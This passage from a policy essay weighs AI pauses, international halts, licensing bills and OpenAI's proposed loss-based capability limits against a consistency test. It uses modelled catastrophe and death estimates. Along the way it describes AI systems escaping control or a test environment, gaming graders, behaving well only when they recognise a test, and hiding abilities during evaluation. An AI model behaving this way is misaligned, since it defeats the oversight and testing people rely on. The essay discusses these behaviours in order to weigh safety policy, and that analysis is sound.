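| International halt, as drafted | Fails | Fails, because of delay and war | Passes only if the restart is no more dangerous than the race it replaced |
| Timed pause | Fails | Passes if it is short | Passes if the leader restarts in time |

Only the last two columns are in dispute.

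### Solo pauses and the rival's AI

Suppose the United States pauses AI development, China doesn't, and years later a Chinese system escapes control and kills everyone. If American companies would otherwise have built a safe system first and used it to protect the world, the pause led to the catastrophe. If the Chinese system would have escaped even without the pause, the pause failed to prevent it. Gan's two columns describe the same difference.

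The test counts only the harm that a solo pause adds. If it counted every catastrophe that a rival causes, a solo pause would always fail. Even so, a defender of the pause has to rule out the case in which American companies would have succeeded, and that case is plausible. If the defender could rule it out, the pause would pass the test but, like a carbon tax of one dollar a ton, would do little about the danger.

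Someone could easily exaggerate the added harm in Gan's figures. In the full-speed race, the follower's AI accounts for 13 points of the 80 percent risk. If the leader cuts its research to the minimum that keeps it ahead, without doing more safety research, the total falls to 72 percent but the follower's part rises to 59 points. Most of that increase comes from cases in which the leader's AI would have caused a catastrophe earlier. The full-speed race ends safely 20 percent of the time, so the slowdown can add at most 20 points.

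Advocates' best reply is that a pause slows the rival too. The AI Futures Project points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal, and that China might regulate its own companies in response. In Gan's model, a follower that overtakes a paused leader has nobody left to copy. Even a leader that waits three years still finishes first, at month 39.6.

Opponents can answer that none of this protects a leader that pauses and never restarts development. *Radical Optionality* adds that strict limits may drive AI development to countries with less oversight. Opponents seem to have the better argument against an indefinite solo pause, but a firm condition for restarting would answer most of that argument.

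The irreversible-loss version does not cover Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, because a dictator who used AI to rule the world forever would still be human. Opponents of a pause can fairly say that permanent tyranny is just as irreversible, and a regulator could widen the harm condition to include it. The solo pause could then fail the test in another way. But the wider condition would also strengthen the case for precautions against AI development, since an American company that controlled superintelligence could become a tyrant too.

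A short pause by a single company passes the test more easily. Anthropic's six-week delay hardly changes who leads the field, though it hardly changes the danger either. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the company's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Even on his optimistic assumption of six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

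### International halts

Under the plausible-mechanism version, a halt lasting decades fails because of the lost benefits alone. Advocates can reply that narrow AI, which the draft treaty deliberately permits, might deliver many of the same cures. If more general AI would prevent only another 1 percent of deaths, the halt would take 16 years to lead to ten million additional deaths. That is a reasonable argument for a halt of several years, but a 30-year halt would still fail.

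Even a short halt carries a danger of war. Limiting enforcement to sanctions and chip controls would remove the most direct route to war, and a short halt might then pass the consistency test. Opponents would say that a determined government could ignore a treaty enforced this way. They may be right, but that would make the halt less effective without making it inconsistent.

The irreversible-loss version is more favorable to a halt. Deaths from delay don't trigger it, and even a large nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The main remaining danger is that the treaty collapses or one country cheats, and AI development then resumes faster than before.

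A takeover after the restart counts against the halt only if the halt made it more likely. Advocates can point to Gan's estimate that a 36-month mutual pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 2.3 percent, because safety knowledge builds up during the pause as well as computing power. Opponents can reply that the estimate assumes everyone complies, the first lab to finish protects everyone else, and steps are no more dangerous when a lab takes them quickly. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the risk could be much higher. A treaty that also stopped safety research would be especially hard to defend, since only computing power would then build up.

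The restart is the part of the treaty that most needs changing. After 36 months, computing power in Gan's model has grown 64-fold, so a lab could resume at its original pace with 0.8 percent of its computing power instead of half. A treaty could require companies to start at that level and increase slowly from there. This would work only if the treaty ended in an orderly way. In case it collapses, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side would be able to destroy the other's computing power. Governments would have to agree on the method in advance, or the destruction could look like the start of a war.

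Opponents also fear that a body with the power to track chips and researchers could become oppressive. Scher and colleagues concede this danger but consider it smaller than the danger of letting a few people control superintelligence. If the harm condition includes permanent tyranny, that comparison would not be enough for the treaty to pass the test. The United States and China's power to each veto the treaty's decisions may help more, because it would make it hard for one ruler to use the treaty to control the world.

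### Timed pauses

The number of deaths from a timed pause depends on how companies restart. Under Gan's assumptions, a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff delays its end by only about five months if research resumes at full effort, because extra computing power makes up for the other seven. A five-month delay causes ten million deaths only if AI would prevent about 37 percent of all deaths. If companies instead restart gradually, at their original pace, the delay is the full 12 months, and preventing 16 percent of deaths is enough. A gradual restart makes a pause safer, but also more likely to fail under the plausible-mechanism version. A six-month pause with a gradual restart is a reasonable compromise, since it fails only if AI would prevent about 32 percent of deaths.

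Under the irreversible-loss version, the dispute is about whether the leader would restart in time. Opponents can point out that estimates vary widely and that a leader using its entire 12 months would have no time left to respond to a surprise. Advocates can answer that the leader doesn't have to know when its rivals will catch up if it watches them and restarts when they come close. This is a good answer if intelligence about their progress is reliable. Otherwise the leader should plan around the shortest credible estimate, about four months, and leave time to restart, which means a pause of around three months.

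A pause that short would be much less effective than a full year. By Gan's formula, three months of safety research at the start of the takeoff would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 55 percent, compared with 15 percent for a year. These figures leave out the risk from the rival's own AI. By reducing copying, better security could make a longer pause safe. Halving the rate of copying extends Gan's 12-month window to almost 15 months. A 12-month pause with safety research also lowers the risk from the rival's AI from 13 percentage points to 10, but that risk rises to 18 points if companies use all the freed computing power to serve customers.

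A timed pause could also give governments time to negotiate an international halt. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying very hard to reach an agreement with China. Research would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and even then the United States would go as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Because Lifland's plan includes a condition for restarting, it avoids the main objection to a solo pause. If the talks succeed, the international halt also has to pass the consistency test.

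If the pause can safely last only three months, negotiators would have little time, so governments would need to work out how to count chips and inspect data centers before it starts. IFP, an American policy organization, recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to build the capacity for this kind of international coordination.

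## Putting a licensing regime through the test

A pause stops safe and dangerous projects alike, whereas under a licensing regime a government examines each project and stops only the ones it considers too dangerous. A *licence* here is the permission a developer must get before training or releasing an AI model. Without it the project is illegal, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the model.

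Most AI laws and bills stop short of licensing. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models (the most capable ones), which *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI, describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company can fulfil these reporting duties without anyone's approval. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a bill from Senator Josh Hawley would require federal testing of the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government stop a release. This power still differs from licensing because a company could release its model if the agency did nothing, whereas a licensing regime would make it wait for approval.

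No jurisdiction appears to require a licence to train frontier AI as of late 2026. China comes closest to requiring one for release. Companies must register a generative AI service with the internet regulator before offering it to the public, and the regulator can hold up the launch. But the review mostly covers the content of the service's answers, and it doesn't apply to a company's internal use of a model. The European Union makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't have to wait for permission.

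### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would create a licensing regime for AI in the United States. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would stop advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Superintelligence would be permanently illegal, and people who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison.

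According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, the bill would require a permit for any work on advanced AI. The head of the department would decide what counts as "advanced", could change the definition as the technology improved, and would have complete access to the companies' digital systems and data centers. The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026. Wilkins thinks it has been gaining support since the Democrats won the November elections, though moderates may not back it.

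The bill combines a pause, a licence and a permanent ban. The ban covers any AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks, which might include models that companies already sell. The ban would fail the plausible-mechanism version because it would prevent cures, and so would the whole bill. But a legislature could adopt the licence without the ban, so the licence should be tested separately.

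Suppose a *broad licence* gives the department all the powers Wilkins describes, with no deadline for decisions and no end date. A *narrow licence* applies only to models more capable than any now in use. The department must decide within 30 days, can refuse a licence only because of dangers named in the law, and can withdraw one if new evidence appears. Companies can appeal to a court, and the law expires after a year unless the legislature renews it.

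### Power and the regulator

Licences tend to protect the companies that already hold them, because tests, lawyers and secure buildings cost a newcomer about as much as they cost a large company. In AI this may add little harm, since hardly any newcomer can afford to train a frontier model. The bigger worry is that a licence would keep the current leader ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Anthropic is now "beating OpenAI at its own game". A few years ago OpenAI was clearly ahead. Reversals like this limit how much power any one company can gather, and they would become rarer if the leader could get its models approved faster than its challengers.

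The companies concerned say they don't want such power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says competition helps "prevent a concentration of power", and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, raises the possibility that a small group could hold the power AI brings. These statements are worth recording, but a company that expects to receive a licence loses nothing by making them.

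A regulator can also come to serve the industry it oversees, which economists call capture. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all. Terry (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei wants the government to impose "his own proposed regulations" on every frontier company. That he proposed them doesn't by itself make them bad, and they would bind Anthropic too. But few people outside the companies know how to examine a frontier model, so an agency would have to hire from the industry or rely on the industry's own reports.

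Nobody has yet seen an AI licensing agency at work, but American nuclear power is a fair comparison, because it too began with a few organizations that understood a dangerous technology far better than the public did. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and licensed them. Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it put promotion ahead of safety. This suggests that capture is likely when one agency has both jobs, and also that a legislature can correct it. But the correction took two decades, and an AI regulator may not have that long.

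The state poses a different danger. In 1972, while *The Washington Post* was investigating Watergate, President Nixon told aides that the paper would have trouble renewing the licences of its television stations. Associates of Nixon were among those who then challenged the licences. The episode shows that a president may want to use licensing against critics, but it doesn't show that this works, because the *Post* kept its licences. Under the broad licence, a president who controlled the department could approve a loyal company, refuse its rivals, and use the department's access to obtain the models.

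### Delay, defense and relocation

If a company trains six generations of models and waits 90 days for approval after each one, the reviews add about a year and a half. By the earlier estimate, that delay would lead to ten million deaths if AI would prevent about 11 percent of all deaths. With 30-day reviews, AI would have to prevent about a third of all deaths for the delay to lead to the same number. The broad licence has no deadline, so the delay has no upper limit.

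Nuclear power gives some idea of how much a licensed technology can slow down. According to OECD figures, 409 reactors opened in the 32 years before the Chernobyl accident and 194 in the three decades after it, so the yearly rate fell by half. Stricter rules contributed, but so did public opposition, high building costs and cheap gas. France had built reactors rapidly under licensing in the 1970s because it wanted energy independence. The comparison suggests that licensing can slow a technology for decades, especially after an accident, but we can't use it to estimate how much an AI licence would slow AI. Software also spreads far faster than reactors, so each month of delay might do more harm.

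Some of the delayed uses would be defensive, such as protection against cyberattacks, which OpenAI lists among the things AI already does. A criminal with a stolen model won't apply for a licence, so during a review attackers could have abilities that defenders lack. This could plausibly cause serious damage, though it is more speculative that the damage would reach ten million victims. A regulator can also easily reduce the danger by letting vetted security teams use a model while the agency reviews it.

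Developers might also leave, since an AI company, unlike the owner of a finished reactor, can move its work by renting computers in another country. Sanders and Casar would respond with international agreements and export controls, which could work while advanced chips come from few suppliers. If these measures failed, a rival could take the lead, as it could under a unilateral pause, though the danger would be milder because licensed companies could keep working.

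### When a licence makes people less careful

A hospital, bank or army might examine an unlicensed model carefully before trusting it with important work, but may skip that check once a government has approved the model. If the government's tests are weak, licensing could then put people in more danger.

Suppose the tests catch a share *c* of dangerous models, and approval multiplies the high-stakes use of the remaining models by *g*. The danger is then

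(1 − *c*) × *g*

times what it was without a licence. If the tests catch 30 percent and approval raises high-stakes use by half, the result is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, so the licence makes things slightly worse. With tests that catch 80 percent, use would have to grow fivefold to cancel the benefit. As with the restart after an international halt, a takeover counts against the licence only if the licence makes it more likely.

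Nobody knows *c* for AI, but it may be low if models learn to pursue a grader's approval, as in the o3 experiment. CongressDocket, which summarizes bills, reports that Hawley's program would include attempts to break a model's safeguards with techniques as sophisticated as those real attackers use. These attempts would help find weak safeguards, but they would be much less useful against a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test.

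False assurance can kill people, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. American regulators certified the plane after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's staff, and two crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Aircraft certification still works very well overall, because engineers know how to test a plane and learn from every crash. An AI agency would start without that knowledge, and a large enough failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. The OECD complains that even in established fields, companies and regulators too often replace real precautions with "make believe" steps that prevent very little.

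### Limits that lift when safeguards improve

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a scheme close to licensing, but without a government. AI companies would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

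OpenAI wants limits even if AI is perfectly aligned, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). It wants the rules to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from its test environment, and that stopping put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

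The proposal needs a way to measure capability. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended eight days earlier. Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of a text, a stage called pretraining. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the fragment that actually comes next at position *i*, its average loss over *N* fragments is

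loss = −(1/*N*) × Σᵢ ln *pᵢ*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on private computer code was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and that its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. On a geometric average, the correct fragment's probability had risen from about 37 percent to 47 percent.

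A limit on loss has an advantage over the draft treaty's limits on computing power because it doesn't weaken as training methods improve. Better methods lower the loss too. A METR commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers loss to computing power as a measure for roughly this reason, but isn't sure it is the right one.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is hard to dispute as a description of what OpenAI has offered so far, but it is too harsh on the idea itself, since a limit that lifts only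 after a demanding demonstration is still a limit.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Kaplan welcomes the proposal, publishes Anthropic's own loss figures and offers to collaborate on shared measures, but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

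The most basic is that loss measures only pretraining. Companies then put models through reinforcement learning, which can make them far more capable without changing the pretraining loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives four examples, scored on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
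|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Loss is also easy to game. A company could change its training methods, at almost no cost, to raise its model's loss without making the model worse. Outsiders can't compare the companies' scores, because each company measures loss on its own private code.

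Kaplan's third point is the most relevant to the consistency requirement. If companies can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, and "that may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models practice tasks for rewards, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. The o3 experiment, which comes from outside Anthropic, supports the same worry.

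Suppose a company wants a model that scores 149. It could combine excellent pretraining with moderate reinforcement learning, but a limit on loss would force it to accept worse pretraining and make up the difference with more reinforcement learning. The resulting model would be just as capable but would have had more of the training that seems to strengthen unintended aims, so the limit would increase the danger of losing control that it was meant to reduce.

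A defender could answer that companies already do as much reinforcement learning as they can, and that it works better on a well-pretrained model, so the limit might still slow them overall. That is quite possible, but nobody has measured which effect is larger, and a regulator who restricts AI because of a plausible mechanism can't demand measurements before taking this one seriously. The evidence against the limit is much the same as the evidence for the threat, because both depend on reinforcement learning producing aims that nobody intended, so a knowledge condition can't easily admit one and exclude the other.

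The objection defeats a limit on pretraining alone, but Pachocki proposed more than that. Kaplan's own account of the proposal mentions limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan would add measurements of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. With these included, a company gains little by switching to reinforcement learning. Loss still seems worth keeping, because a finished model might hide its abilities during a test, and that is probably harder to do when the test is a raw score for predicting text.

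### The verdicts

| Remedy | Possibility version | Plausible-mechanism version | Irreversible-loss version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad licence | Fails | Fails, because the delay has no limit | Passes only if weak tests and relocation don't make a takeover more likely |
| Narrow licence | Fails | Passes unless AI would prevent a large share of deaths | Passes on the same condition, which is easier to meet |
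| Limit on pretraining loss alone | Fails | Fails, because of the push towards reinforcement learning | Fails for the same reason |

The narrow licence meets the condition in the last column more easily because the agency can withdraw approval, and because companies have less reason to leave a country whose agency must decide within 30 days. Good tests matter more than either of these features. If the agency can't tell a safe model from one that has learned to pass the tests, it should say publicly that a licence doesn't guarantee safety, which would keep *g* low.

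The verdicts change if the harm condition also covers permanent tyranny. The broad licence then fails, because it lets one official choose who builds the world's most powerful technology and gives that official access to everything they build. The Nixon case is a small precedent for misusing such a power, and the evidence for the risk of tyranny is no weaker than the evidence for an AI takeover. The narrow licence comes closer to passing, but the outcome depends on whether its limits would last.

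### Whether a government can correct a licence

A fixed rule keeps doing harm until someone repeals it. If a rule leads to *h* deaths a year and a government reliably ends or repairs it within *t* years, it leads to at most *h* × *t* deaths in total. If the agency misused the narrow licence to refuse every application for a year, the refusals would cause ten million deaths only if AI would have prevented about 16 percent of all deaths. A permanent ban would eventually reach that total even if AI would prevent only 1 percent. An adjustable licence can therefore pass where a fixed rule with the same immediate effects fails. The OECD gives similar advice about hydrogen, recommending "stepwise, scalable and experimental approaches" over a single yes-or-no decision.

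Critics answer that governments rarely loosen rules as readily as they tighten them. An agency gets the blame for a disaster it allowed, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if it had approved a model sooner. Nuclear rules tightened after accidents and were slow to loosen. If legislators are likely to renew the licensing requirement every year, the yearly laws are stages of one plan, and the regulator has to test the plan as a whole, just as with the ten reactor closures. This objection is strong, and an expiry date helps only if renewal requires a new justification that includes an estimate of the harm the delay has caused.

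Some mistakes also can't be corrected. An agency can withdraw approval for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The narrow licence should therefore treat publishing a model for download as a separate step that needs much better evidence of safety.

Lasting concentration of power is the hardest case, because the people who gain from a licence may end up controlling whether it continues. A company that has become dominant can lobby for renewal, and a government that relies on the company's AI may not want to refuse. If either gained control of a superintelligence, courts and elections might no longer restrain it, and the licence's expiry date would have no effect. Advocates of licensing are right that this could also happen without a licence, and they can add that an agency able to refuse permission is one of the few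 bodies that could stop a company from becoming that powerful. But the test concerns the risk the broad licence adds, and most of that comes from the official's freedom to redefine "advanced" and the department's complete access to the models. A legislature could write the threshold into law, have a separate body run the tests, and forbid the department to copy the models or use them for its own purposes.
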